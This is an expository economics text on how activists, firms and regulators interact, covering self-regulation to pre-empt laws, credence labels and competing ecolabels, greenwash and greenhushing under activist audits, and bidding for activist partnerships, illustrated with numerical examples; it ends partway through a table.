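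Society gains from this law if the two improvements together are worth more than the 2 they cost, since the 4 in business only moves between the firms. But the converted firm wants the law whether or not society gains. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one possible motive for voluntary pollution cuts is the hope of bringing about standards that raise rivals' costs. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* notes that special interests use policy to gain at the expense of both their rivals and the public. An activist that recruits such an ally may get a law that benefits the ally more than anyone else.

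#### Stopping where legislators deadlock

Firms can also use self-regulation to keep a law from passing. In Baron's *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (2014), a firm improves just enough to reach the gridlock interval, the range of practices that legislators cannot agree to change.

Suppose a bill needs the votes of two legislators. One wants the firm's practices at 4 and the other at 8, and each prefers whatever is closer to that ideal. If the firm is at 0, a committee chair who wants strict rules can propose 8, which the first legislator will accept because it is no further from 4 than 0 is. If the firm voluntarily moves to 4, the first legislator will reject anything stricter, so no bill passes and the firm has made half the change the law would have required.

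An activist can push the firm further than any legislature would have. If the activist will campaign against any firm below 5, the firm may go to 5. In Baron's model the firm also lobbies to make its self-regulation cheaper. The activist can respond by making the issue matter more to the constituents of the legislators who cast the deciding votes. Lobbying then costs more, so the firm lobbies less and self-regulates more.

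Whether society gains from the firm's move to 4 depends on the right level. If it is 5, self-regulation comes closer to it than the law would have. If it is 8, the firm has permanently avoided stricter requirements that would have been better for society.

#### Satisfying people before they organise

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its model, consumers want less pollution but have to spend money to organise and lobby for a law. Firms can first cut pollution enough that consumers no longer find lobbying worthwhile.

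Suppose lobbying would win consumers a clean-up of 10 units, each worth 1 to them, at a cost of 4, leaving them a net gain of 6. If the law would require 10 units whatever the firms did beforehand, a voluntary clean-up of 6 units is enough to keep consumers from lobbying. Consumers are as well off as they would be with the law, and the firms save money. The air is dirtier than it would be under the law, but nobody pays for a political fight.

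The result changes if voluntary clean-up affects the law consumers could get by lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues focus on the case where early action raises the final standard. If each voluntary unit raises the standard by 0.2, firms have to clean up 7.5 units to prevent lobbying, and consumers gain. If each unit lowers it by 0.2, 5 units are enough, and consumers are worse off than if they had lobbied. The claim that everyone benefits therefore holds only if early action doesn't weaken consumers' threat to lobby.

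Making lobbying cheaper for consumers doesn't always help them either. In the favourable case, if lobbying costs them 2, firms voluntarily clean up 10 units. If it costs 1.5, firms would have to clean up 10.6 to prevent it, more than the law would require if they did nothing first. Firms that can lobby cheaply would rather fight the law, and consumers get 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn against government subsidies that make it too easy for consumers to intervene.

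Their evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated. American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to environmental groups had lower emissions per dollar of industrial output, as the theory predicts. But membership is also higher where people are better educated and less likely to vote Republican, and firms in such places may have had other reasons to keep emissions low, including fear of a boycott.

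*Regulation, Corporate Social Responsibility and Activism* presents a model in which more activism by consumers can let self-regulation crowd out formal regulation inefficiently. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz provide some experimental support in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which tested how voters, activists and government officials respond to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes discouraged all three groups from seeking stricter rules. This shows that firms can head off a law by doing relatively little, but not whether the law would have been worth its cost.

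### Unelected and sometimes wrong

Greenpeace answers to its donors, and in the Brent Spar affair it overturned an elected government's decision while relying on a wrong estimate. Why should anyone want activists to have this power?

Daubanes and Rochet point out that voters chose neither the activists' influence nor the industry's. By their count, American companies spent over $36 billion on lobbying between 2002 and 2014, while American activist groups spent $2.3 billion. If regulators are biased and the bias is hard to correct, we should compare activism with the regulation we actually have.

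This defence works only if the regulator really is captured. Suppose the regulator in the first example is honest, but the radical activist with a typical error of 20 believes it is captured. The activist then blocks 16 percent of the good projects, and for each one society loses the 6 it would have gained plus the 2 spent on preparations. Society's average gain falls from 4.5 to 3.5. The model excludes this mistake by assuming that activists know whether the firm has bought the regulator. Real activists have to guess, and it is tempting to blame capture when the regulator disagrees with them.

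Activists may also be less independent than the model assumes. Daubanes and Rochet mention the suspicion that some work for the target's competitors, and concede that their results would be weaker if the industry could manipulate activists.

The law could make activists pay for their mistakes, but it would first have to identify them. When the French consumer association UFC called for a boycott of Shell over the wreck of the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, it had to pay a fine equal to Shell's estimated lost sales. Such a fine grows with the success of the boycott, so it deters an activist with a good case at least as much as one with a bad case. Giving activists better information looks more promising. In the first table, cutting the radical activist's typical error from 20 to 8 raises society's gain from 0.9 to 4.5 without making the activist less radical.

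## Activists as certifiers, and competition between labels

Buyers depend on good information as much as activists do. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before buying it and learn how well it lasts after a few washes, but cannot tell from wearing it whether a child sewed it. Economists call this last quality a credence attribute because buyers cannot check it even after using the product.

Suppose concerned buyers would together pay a firm 10 extra if they were certain it was clean, and clean production costs the firm 4. The firm could earn 6 by going clean. But if buyers pay the premium to any firm that claims to be clean, a dirty firm can lie and keep the whole 10. Buyers foresee this and pay nothing extra, so no firm goes clean.

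A high price doesn't prove good conduct either, since a dirty firm can charge it too. In *Watching the Watchers*, Mahenc and Volle (2019) study two firms that pledge good conduct and then set prices. Without independent monitoring, buyers learn nothing from the prices and the firms break their pledges. Even imperfect monitoring allows equilibria in which a firm keeps its pledge and its price becomes a credible signal of good conduct.

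### How accurate a report must be

Feddersen and Gilligan (2001), in *Saints and Markets*, find that an activist who supplies the missing information can change what firms and consumers do and raise welfare. This information can also support an equilibrium in which firms' products differ in a credence attribute, which consumers never observe for themselves.

In a simple game, two firms each choose clean or dirty production, an activist investigates and publishes a report, and then the firms set prices and consumers buy. The activist exposes a dirty firm with probability a, and we assume for now that it never accuses a clean one. *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Calveras and Ganuza, 2010) uses reports of this kind in a model with one firm that can choose to be clean.

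Suppose buyers expect firm A to be clean and firm B to be dirty. If A is clean, it earns the premium of 10 minus the cost of 4, or 6. If it cheats, the activist exposes it with probability a, so it earns 10(1 − a) on average. A therefore stays clean if 10a is at least 4, so the activist has to catch at least 40 percent of cheats. In general, the activist's accuracy has to be at least the cost of good conduct divided by the premium.

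Firm B has no reason to become clean too. Two clean firms would compete for the same buyers, and if this cut the premium to 3 each, B could not recover its cost of 4. B can't gain by pretending to be clean either, because buyers who expect it to be dirty would put a favourable report down to luck, knowing that dirty firms sometimes escape exposure. For the same reason, there is another equilibrium in which both firms are dirty. If buyers expect A to cheat, they pay no premium even after a favourable report.

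The required accuracy changes if buyers are less sure of A, if the activist makes false accusations, or if an exposed firm faces a campaign as well as losing the premium.

| Case | Share of cheats the activist must catch |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% |
| 20 percent chance that A cannot go clean at any cost | 45% |
| The same, and the activist accuses 10 percent of clean firms | 77% |
| Starting case, but an exposed cheat also suffers a campaign costing 6 | 25% |

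False accusations do so much damage because buyers know that any accusation might be false. In the third row, an accused firm still has a 34 percent chance of being clean, so buyers still pay it a premium of 3.4. This reduces both what a cheat loses when exposed and what a clean firm gains from good conduct. If buyers were certain that A was clean, they would dismiss any accusation as a mistake, and A could cheat freely. Errors like Greenpeace's estimate of the oil in the Brent Spar therefore help dirty firms as well as hurting innocent ones.

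The last row adds people who may not be customers. Baron's *Credence attributes, voluntary organizations, and social pressure* (2011) distinguishes consumers who pay a premium from citizens who put pressure on firms. Even if nobody would pay a premium, the threat of a campaign costing 6 would keep A clean as long as the activist caught two thirds of cheats.

In Baron's theory, the voluntary organisations that firms form can protect an industry from a campaign. They can also assure buyers that members supply the credence attribute, which lets members distinguish their products from those of other firms. The assurance has to be credible, so an organisation that never checks its members, like Responsible Care in its first decade, provides little of this benefit.

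A firm may want the activist to be accurate. Calveras and Ganuza point out that after choosing its technology, a firm is tempted to obscure bad news, for example by advertising. Suppose the advertising would cut the activist's chance of exposing a cheat from 50 to 35 percent. Buyers who expect it will no longer trust a favourable report, and a firm that would have chosen the clean technology loses its profit of 6. It would do better to give up control over the information. Calveras and Ganuza suggest that this is one reason for partnerships such as those between Starbucks and Conservation International and between Chiquita and the Rainforest Alliance.

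### Believing an activist with an agenda

Concerned buyers and an activist often agree about which of two firms is better, even if the activist cares much more about the difference. This agreement can be enough to make the activist's report believable.

Suppose firm A is clean, firm B is dirty, and they have 100 customers between them. If the activist reports this truthfully, 60 customers buy from A and 40 from B. If it condemns both firms and the customers believe it, 10 stop buying and the other 90 split equally between A and B. The lie would raise B's sales from 40 to 45, so an activist that objects only to dirty production tells the truth.

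An activist that also objects to clean production may not report truthfully. Condemning both firms cuts A's sales from 60 to 45. If the activist thinks a clean unit does more than a third as much harm as a dirty one, the fall in A's sales matters more to it than the rise in B's, and it prefers to condemn both. Buyers who know its views will then ignore it, and A loses its reason to be clean. So a group that opposes all logging is a poor judge of which logging company is best, however good its investigators are. Mahenc and Volle cite Feddersen and Gilligan on the danger that a certifier biased towards environmental protection will mislead consumers.

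### Two labels, one strict and one lax

A label turns the activist's report into a standard that firms can choose to meet. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), Fischer and Lyon compare a label run by an activist with one run by an industry association. To isolate the effect of competition, they assume that labels are always accurate and that consumers understand them.

Firms in the model differ in how much a unit of improvement costs them. Consumers pay more for a stricter label, but each further unit of improvement adds less to the price. Each firm that meets a stricter standard therefore improves more, but fewer firms find it worthwhile to meet. The activist chooses the standard that maximizes total improvement, while the association chooses the one that maximizes profit. If only one of them offers a label, it is stricter when the activist offers it, under fairly general conditions.

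In the main numerical example, costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 per unit, and a standard of s earns a premium of ln(1 + s).

| Labels on offer | Activist's standard | Firms meeting it | Industry's standard | Firms meeting it | Improvement per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist's only | 9 | 15.6% | | | 140 |
| Industry's only | | | 2.16 | 43.2% | 94 |
| Both | 9 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 140 |

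When the industry association adds its own label, the activist loses almost half of the firms that used its label. The improvement lost when these firms switch to the easier standard equals the improvement gained from firms that previously had no label. The association sets a lower standard than it would without a rival, because the firms that can improve most cheaply have taken the activist's stricter label. Improvement costs the remaining firms more, so they do better under a lower standard.

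The two effects cancel out whenever costs are spread evenly, but not in general. Suppose a strict label requires 10 units of improvement and earns a premium of 8, while a weak label requires 4 units and earns 5. The table shows what three kinds of firm would gain from each label.

| Firm's cost per unit | Gain from the strict label | Gain from the weak label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
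| 1 | −2 | 1 |

If the strict label is the only one, the first two kinds of firm adopt it. When the weak label is added, the third kind adopts it, but the second kind also switches to it. With 20 firms of the first kind, 50 of the second and 30 of the third, total improvement falls from 700 to 520. With 30 of the second kind and 50 of the third, it rises from 500 to 520. The firms' combined profits rise in both cases, and Fischer and Lyon prove that an industry never loses by adding its own label to an activist's.

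Fischer and Lyon find in simulations that a second label helps when a few firms can improve cheaply and most cannot, and does harm when most firms have similar costs. They therefore suggest that competition between labels may be useful in an industry's early years and harmful later, once most firms have learned to improve cheaply.

#### Labels with several tiers

An activist could try to reach both groups of firms by offering a strict and a basic standard itself. LEED, for example, rates buildings as Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum. But a basic standard also attracts firms that could have met the strict one.

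Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, calculate how far the activist must compromise. Suppose a market has 100 buyers, 20 low-cost firms that can afford to meet a standard of at most 10, and 30 other firms that can afford at most 3. Under their formulas, each unit the basic tier requires lowers the highest standard the low-cost firms will accept by one unit. A basic tier of 3 therefore allows a top tier of 7. Total improvement is 20 × 7 + 30 × 3 = 230, compared with 200 from a strict label alone and 150 from a basic label alone.

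The activist gets this result only if it has no rival. If the activist and an industry association both offer several tiers, environmental protection is always lower than under the activist alone, but if each is limited to a single standard, competition may increase protection. This is probably because an association with one label has to choose which group of firms to serve, whereas an association with several can undercut the activist everywhere.

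### The forestry labels

The Forest Stewardship Council and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative are the obvious test of these models. According to Fischer and Lyon, a coalition including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund started the Council in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. The timber industry's more flexible Initiative followed a year later.

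The relative sizes of the schemes fit the theory. By 2012, the Council had certified 143 million hectares of forest, while the Initiative and other labels under the same international umbrella had certified 232 million. Together they covered about 13 percent of the world's productive forests. These totals include many national schemes besides the American one, so they allow only a rough comparison between an activists' label and an industry's.

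The model fits the changes in the standards less well. In the model, an industry loosens its own label when it faces competition from a stricter one, but the two forestry schemes grew more alike, apparently because the Initiative became stricter.

One explanation is that activists attacked the Initiative, which the activist in Fischer and Lyon's model cannot do. In May 2005 a group took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that called the Initiative a "historic greenwashing effort" and compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. In the example with three kinds of firm, suppose such attacks cut the weak label's premium from 5 to 4.2. The 50 middling firms now gain only 1.8 from the weak label and return to the strict one, while the 30 high-cost firms still gain 0.2 and stay. Total improvement rises to 820, more than the strict label achieves alone. If the attacks push the premium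 below 4, the high-cost firms drop out and the total falls back to 700. An activist in this position does best to criticise the rival label without destroying it. The industry can try to win back the lost premium by tightening its standard.

The effect of all this on forests is much harder to establish. A hectare can count as certified even if its owner was already managing it well, so the area certified measures participation, not improvement. Fischer and Lyon say that testing their model would take a substantial database on labels, and they cite a 2011 review by Blackman and Rivera that found too little evidence for firm conclusions about how an industry's structure affects a label's performance. The standards also keep changing, and Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2015) complain that few studies of certification take this trend into account. A study that treats "certified" as meaning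 the same thing in 1998 and 2012 may be averaging over two quite different programmes.

### Too many labels

Some activists' labels compete with each other. A box of tea may carry the Rainforest Alliance's label, which concerns the environment, or Fairtrade's, which concerns how growers and companies divide the profits. In *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, Heyes and Martin (2017) model activists that each run a label on a different issue. New activists enter as long as they value the good their label does more than the cost of setting it up.

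Heyes and Martin find that when the number of activists is fixed, competing labels set standards that are too high, though people often expect competition to lower them. Each activist counts the good its label does but not what it costs firms and their customers, so it will give up some sales for a stricter standard. Labels with similar standards pick up those sales, which lets them become stricter too. When new labels enter, standards fall because each label has to compete harder for buyers.

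Suppose each unit of good conduct is worth 1 to society and 1 to a buyer who cares about that issue, and s units add s²/2 to the cost of a product. The best standard is 1, where one more unit costs what it is worth. The formulas in *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Martin, 2017) imply that three labels would each set a standard of 1.26 and ten would each set 1.09. As the number of labels grows, the standard approaches 1, which is also what firms would choose if they could prove their conduct without a label.

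But the labels themselves cost money. Activists in the model keep entering until the cost of setting up labels uses up the entire social benefit. In the example, there are ten labels when each costs the equivalent of 0.11 per buyer. Society is then worse off by 0.60 per buyer, which is what the good conduct costs to produce. Two labels with a standard of 1 would have left it better off by 0.28. (These figures leave out the satisfaction that buyers get from a clear conscience, which would make both results look better.)

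Heyes and Martin conclude that labels are too strict, but they assume that buyers value good conduct at what it is worth to society. If buyers value it less than that, a standard that looks too strict may be about right. Heyes and Martin's conclusion is compatible with Fischer and Lyon's criticism of lax industry labels, because Fischer and Lyon measure only the improvement, while Heyes and Martin subtract its cost.

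In *Inefficient NGO labels*, Heyes and Martin (2018) show that an established activist may narrow the scope of its label to deter a competitor, which lowers welfare. A "sustainability" label covers much more than a "bird-friendliness" label, so narrowing can leave real problems without a label.

### Who pays the certifier

A certifier paid by the firms it certifies loses income when it exposes one of them. Suppose it has 100 clients that each pay 1 a year, and its discount factor is 0.8. Exposing a client costs it future fees worth 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it covers up cheating and outsiders find out, it loses all its clients and future fees worth 400. With one cheat among its clients, it is better off telling the truth if the chance of discovery is above 1 percent. Outsiders will find 30 cheats more easily than one, but exposing them all would cost the certifier 120, so the chance of discovery has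 to be above 30 percent.

Activists' labels appear to need monitoring by other activists. Mahenc and Volle report that environmental groups have long warned of illegal logging in China, Peru and Romania by companies carrying the Forest Stewardship Council's label. They also mention concerns about conflicts of interest at the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries.

Fischer and Lyon cite a 1999 model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a profit-maximising certifier sets a low standard and takes the industry's gains through high fees. They consider this unrealistic for environmental labels, whose certifiers are often non-profits close to bankruptcy. I don't find this very reassuring, because an organisation close to bankruptcy can least afford to lose a client.

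An activist funded by donations has the opposite problem from a certifier paid by firms, which catches too few cheats. If campaigns bring in members and money, the activist gains from accusing firms, including some clean ones, and so makes too many false accusations. With the earlier numbers, these can harm honest firms as much as missed cheats do.

Donors also influence which issues an activist looks into. In another part of his thesis, Martin models organisations that compete for donations by choosing their missions. A broad mission lets an organisation spend money where it does the most good, but donors prefer one devoted to their own cause, so competition makes missions too narrow. A label may therefore be accurate about rainforests, because its sponsor's donors care about them, while nobody has checked how the company treats its workers.

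## Selective disclosure under threat of an activist's audit

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as disclosing good information about a firm's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, so that the firm looks better than it is. For example, Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment although only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had it, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Lyon and Maxwell also describe a US government programme that let electric utilities report on individual projects instead of the whole company. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported cuts in greenhouse gases, but their actual emissions rose, while emissions from the utilities that stayed out fell.

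Many people use "greenwash" to mean more than selective disclosure. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) includes overstatement, and gives the example of Deutsche Bank, which paid the US Securities and Exchange Commission $25 million for exaggerating how much weight its funds gave to environmental and social factors. An outsider can expose a false claim by checking it, but when a firm discloses selectively, the claim is true and the outsider has to find out what is missing. Vague claims, such as a green flower in a logo, can't be checked at all.

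A firm that meant its emissions target when it announced it was hiding nothing at the time, so breaking that promise later isn't greenwash in this sense either. Salvador (2026), in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, reports that among companies in a Harvard database, 83 percent of those that announced an emissions target revised it before the target year.

### What the activist looks for

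In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has two activities, each with a good or a bad result for the environment. The firm may not know how an activity turned out, perhaps because it never measured the pollution. The game then runs as follows:

1. The firm learns each result with a probability that everyone knows.
2. It publishes some, all or none of the results it has learned. It can't invent a result, because outsiders can verify whatever it publishes.
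3. If it publishes one good result and nothing about the other activity, the activist investigates. With some probability the activist discovers that the firm was hiding a bad result, and runs a campaign that harms the firm.

Investors value the firm on what it has published, and the manager wants to maximize that value. The firm can hide a bad result only because investors can't be sure it knows the result. This uncertainty also means the activist has to investigate early, because once all the results come out, nobody can tell which ones the firm had known about.

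The activist punishes hypocrisy but not bad results alone, so a firm that hides two bad results and boasts of nothing escapes punishment. Lyon and Maxwell think real activists behave this way. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwash, while Exxon, which had spent years casting doubt on climate change, attracted less attention. Lyon and Maxwell assume the activist follows this rule and don't ask whether investigating is worthwhile for the activist, which was the main question about threats in the earlier models.

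### The price of hiding a bad result

Only a firm that knows of one good and one bad result has a difficult choice. Suppose each result is equally likely to be good or bad, the firm learns it with probability 0.8, and investors value a good result at 12 and a bad one at 0.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, each has a good result to publish from one of its two activities. Twenty firms don't know how their other activity turned out, and for 10 of those it turned out well. Another 40 know that it turned out well and publish that too. If the remaining 40, who know that it turned out badly, all hide it, investors see 60 firms that are silent about their second activity, of which only 10 have a good result. The chance of a good result is therefore 1/6 for a silent firm, compared with 1/2 across all 100 firms.

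Investors therefore value a missing result at 2, so a firm that hides a bad one gains 2. Hiding it becomes unprofitable if the expected penalty is above 2. For example, if the activist catches one in four firms that hide bad results, the campaign has to cost a caught firm more than 8.

But an expected penalty slightly above 2 doesn't end greenwash. As fewer firms hide bad results, silence looks less suspicious, so a firm gains more by hiding its own. If no firm hid anything, every silent firm would be one that didn't know its result, investors would value the missing result at 6, and a firm could gain 6 by hiding. When the expected penalty is between 2 and 6, firms hide bad results some of the time. Half of them hide at 3 and a quarter at 4, by Lyon and Maxwell's formula, and all of them stop at 6.

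### Why middling firms greenwash most

In the next table, the expected penalty is still 3, but the firm learns each result only half the time. The table shows what a firm with one good and one bad result does, depending on how likely investors thought a good result was.

| Chance that a result is good | What the firm publishes |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Both results |
| 25% to 40% | Both, or only the good one |
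| 40% to 86% | Only the good one |
| 86% to 94% | Only the good one, or nothing |
| Above 94% | Nothing |

A firm with poor prospects gains little by hiding a bad result, because investors assume that any result it leaves out is bad. A firm with excellent prospects gains little by publishing a good result, because investors already expect one, so it publishes nothing and avoids the audit. A firm with middling prospects can gain both by publishing a good result, which investors were not already expecting, and by hiding a bad one, because investors think a missing result might be good.

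### When audits silence a firm

The firms at the bottom of the table are the paper's main surprise. Suppose a firm's results are good 90 percent of the time and it learns each one half the time. It now knows of one good and one bad result. If investors expect such firms to say nothing, its choices are worth the following:

| What the firm publishes | Value to investors |
|---|---|
| Both results | 12 |
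| Only the good one | 22.8, minus the expected penalty |
| Nothing | 18.6 |

Investors value the firm highly when it stays silent because they know that it usually does well and often hasn't measured its results. If the expected penalty for greenwash, which here means publishing only the good result, is above about 4.2, the firm does better by staying silent. No penalty makes it publish both results, because silence is worth 6.6 more to it than full disclosure. A severe penalty therefore leaves the public knowing less than it would without the activist, since the firm now hides the good result as well as the bad one.

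In general, let g be the chance that a result is good and k the chance that the firm knows it. Among firms that publish nothing because they have nothing good to report, a result is good with probability g(1 − k)/(1 − gk). If this is above one half, silence is worth more than admitting to one good and one bad result. The condition simplifies to

g > 1/(2 − k).

When k = 0.5, harsh penalties lead firms to publish nothing if their results are good more than 67 percent of the time. When k = 0.8, the threshold is 83 percent. Harsher penalties push firms below the threshold towards publishing everything.

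Lyon and Maxwell conclude that activists who want more disclosure should audit firms that probably have something bad to report and probably know it. Activists don't always choose targets this way. Breitinger and Bonardi, for instance, found that companies in a sustainability index attracted more criticism than others.

### Making firms measure their own performance

A firm that is known to measure its pollution can't make its silence look like ignorance. If the firm in the last example learns its results 95 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 95 percent, above the firm's own 90 percent. At an expected penalty of 6, the firm now publishes both results of a mixed record 58 percent of the time and only the good one otherwise, whereas in the last example it said nothing. At an expected penalty of 10.8, it always publishes both.

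The firm has no reason in the model to start measuring by itself. Its average value beforehand is the same whether or not it will learn its results, and once it has a bad one, it would rather investors thought it didn't know. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that get firms to adopt environmental management systems, which include procedures for measuring a firm's impact. They cite a finding by Magali Delmas that many American firms avoided one such system, ISO 14001, to limit public access to internal information. (The model leaves out the other benefits of measuring, such as finding waste.)

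A badly drafted disclosure rule can backfire. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the accounting professor Mirko Heinle discussed a proposal that would have required American firms to disclose their supply-chain emissions only if they were trying to cut them or had set targets for them. A firm could avoid the requirement by setting no target.

### Do audits increase disclosure?

Some early evidence fits the prediction for firms with poor prospects. Lyon and Maxwell cite Reid and Toffel's 2009 study of the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors ask companies to report their emissions. Shareholder resolutions did more to increase disclosure in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than elsewhere. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the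 environment in their annual reports. But longer reports don't necessarily contain more bad news. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of studies that analyse company texts by computer, describes evidence that larger emitters disclose more and that reports mostly stress the positive.

The model may explain why studies disagree about whether cleaner firms disclose more than dirty ones. If penalties are high enough to prevent all greenwashing and firms learn each result half the time, a firm whose results are good 60 percent of the time publishes 0.72 results on average. At 70 percent, the average falls to 0.60 because the firm now publishes nothing when its results are mixed. At 90 percent, it rises to 0.86 because most of what the firm learns is good. A researcher could therefore find either pattern, depending on which firms were in the sample.

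### Firms that go quiet

"Greenhushing" means deliberately saying little about good environmental performance. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) looks for it among 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company from 0 to 100 on internal action, such as choosing suppliers by environmental criteria, and on public disclosure. Disclosure rises with internal action up to a point and then falls. In the simpler estimates, that point is an internal action score of about 80, far above the median company's 42. It drops to 45 when the study compares each company with itself over time and controls for the previous year's disclosure.

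At the same level of internal action, companies with no public controversies score 2.6 points lower on disclosure than those with the worst record. Their disclosure also starts to fall at a slightly lower level of internal action. Both results weaken or disappear in comparisons of the same company over time, perhaps because most companies' records of controversy hardly change. The fall in disclosure is not robust either. When the study sorts companies into ten groups by internal action, disclosure falls in the top groups only if the estimate controls for the previous year's disclosure. Otherwise it keeps rising, but more and more slowly, as it would if the most active companies were running out of things to disclose.

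Unlike in Lyon and Maxwell's model, scrutiny in the study's own model always helps a well-run company on average, though it helps less if people already trust the company. Suppose scrutiny clears a well-run company 80 percent of the time and a badly run one 40 percent of the time. If people initially think there is a 30 percent chance that a company is well run, and it is, scrutiny raises their estimate by 9 percentage points on average. If they start at 90 percent, the gain is less than 1 point. A company that is already trusted therefore goes quiet because publicity is no longer worth its cost, rather than out of fear of an activist.

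Surveys and word counts show larger changes. When the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed 1,400 companies in 12 countries, 58 percent were cutting back on their communications and 18 percent had no plans to publicise their science-based climate targets, according to Euromoney's *From greenwashing to green hushing*. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* reports that the use of sustainability terms in S&P 500 companies' earnings calls fell by 76 percent in three years.

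Activists are probably not the main cause of the American decline. In ECGI's *Staying under the radar*, the accounting researcher Khrystyna Bochkay writes that American companies began dropping terms such as "net zero" from their annual reports in 2024 while still discussing energy and supply chains. Use of one voluntary reporting standard fell in the United States after 2023 but kept growing elsewhere, which points to the American political backlash against policies such as net zero. Because a backlash makes good news itself harmful to report, measuring performance more carefully would not make these firms disclose more.

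Canada provides a closer parallel to a harsher audit. In June 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring companies to prove their environmental claims. Reuters' *Canada oil sands group removes online content over federal anti-greenwashing rules* (2024) reports that the Pathways Alliance, a group of the largest oil sands producers, responded by deleting everything about its environmental goals from its website and social media. The group blamed "significant uncertainty" about the law. Its uncertainty about what it could prove fits the model, but the model predicts silence from firms with excellent prospects, and oil sands producers hardly fit that description. The law also covers unproven claims, whereas the activist in the model punishes omissions.

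In a student thesis, Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) examine the European Union's proposed Green Claims Directive. After its introduction, companies that greenwashed tended to say less about the environment to investors. There was no such link for what they told consumers, although those are the people a boycott would have to reach.

### Silence and conduct

None of this shows that quiet firms do less for the environment. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, they cannot do less, because the chance of a good result is fixed and audits affect only what firms publish. The Pathways Alliance said it remained committed to reducing its environmental impact, though a firm that had abandoned that goal could say the same. *Sounds of silence* (Hulbert, 2026) reports a study that found up to a quarter of firms make substantial environmental improvements and choose not to communicate them. By 2025, however, Bochkay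 and her colleagues were finding less discussion of action in American reports as well as fewer labels, and they could not yet tell whether firms were hiding their efforts or cutting them back.

*Greenwashing* (2024) gives more direct evidence on how firms that greenwash behave, using the earnings calls of American companies from 2007 to 2021. Companies that greenwashed more went on to have more environmental incidents and enforcement actions. They also had higher carbon emissions and no more green innovation than other companies. These are correlations, and they depend on how greenwashing is measured. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) finds that whether a company counts as a greenwasher can depend on which rating agency is used.

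A firm's silence may also affect what other firms do. Trellis points out that peer pressure drives much corporate action on climate, and competitors can't feel pressure from a target they don't know about.

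## Several activists: confrontation, cooperation and competition

A firm that satisfies one activist may still have to deal with others. The office-supplies chain Staples stopped buying from Asia Pulp & Paper, which activists accused of destroying Indonesian forests. Staples resumed buying after the supplier pledged to protect forests, and agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) kept protesting at Staples stores and urging consumers to write to the chief executive. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* argues that RAN's pressure made Greenpeace a more appealing partner and so strengthened its position with Staples.

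Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and they use the term for two different things. A radical's threat may let a moderate obtain more from a firm than it could alone. Or the radical's presence may make the moderate look more reasonable. The threat helps the moderate only if the radical can hurt the firm and the moderate can offer some protection. Looking reasonable by comparison requires neither. (The "radical" in this literature is usually confrontational as well as demanding, though a group with modest demands can also run a boycott.)

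### Bidding for a partner

*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) bases its model on the threat of a campaign. A confrontational activist makes this threat when demanding a change, while a cooperative activist offers expertise or public legitimacy. The more firms fear the campaign, the harder they compete to work with the cooperative activist.

In 2016 Baron, Neale and Rao turned this competition into a bidding game. Two firms each offer the cooperative activist an improvement that would cost them x. The activist picks one of them and gives it a reward r, such as an endorsement. The partnership also shields that firm, so the confrontational activist campaigns against the other one, which loses h. A firm ends up with r − x if the activist picks it and −h if not, so it will raise its offer until

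x = r + h,

the reward plus the harm avoided.

Suppose the endorsement is worth 20 and a campaign costs its target 30. Each firm then offers 50. The firm that becomes the partner spends 50 and receives an endorsement worth 20, so it loses 30, the same as the firm that faces the campaign. Partnership protects it from the campaign, but it pays the full value of that protection. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a single activist could also demand r + h, but it had to inflict the harm itself whenever a firm refused. Here another activist carries out the threat, and the cooperative activist profits from it.

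Firms offer less if they don't know which of them the activist prefers, because a slightly lower offer can still win. Suppose the activist's bias could be worth anything from 8 in firm A's favour to 2 in firm B's, with all values equally likely. By the model's formulas, A offers 44 and B offers 46, and the activist picks A 60 percent of the time. On average A loses 26.4 and B loses 28.4, so a firm has some reason to make itself liked before any activist arrives.

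Baron also works out which firms end up with which activist. If firms would reject the confrontational activist's demand, the cooperative activist chooses a socially responsible firm, and the confrontational one campaigns against a firm that only maximises profit. If the threat is strong enough that firms would accept the demand, the cooperative activist has no preference between the firms. Observed campaigns should therefore be against profit-maximisers, while responsible firms have partners. This makes it hard to judge partnerships by their results, because partner firms would have better records even if the partnerships achieved nothing.

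Activists do seem to specialise. When the media company GreenBiz surveyed its panel of 3,200 firms, the Environmental Defense Fund, The Nature Conservancy and the World Wildlife Fund fell into the category "Trusted Partners". RAN fell into "The Uninvited", although firms gave it a middling score for credibility.

### Paying for someone else's campaign

If a stronger threat brings the cooperative activist better offers, the activist may want to help pay for it. The next table uses the numbers from an experiment that Baron, Neale and Rao based on their model, with a reward of $20.

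| Spending on the campaign | Harm to the target | Offer to the cooperative activist |
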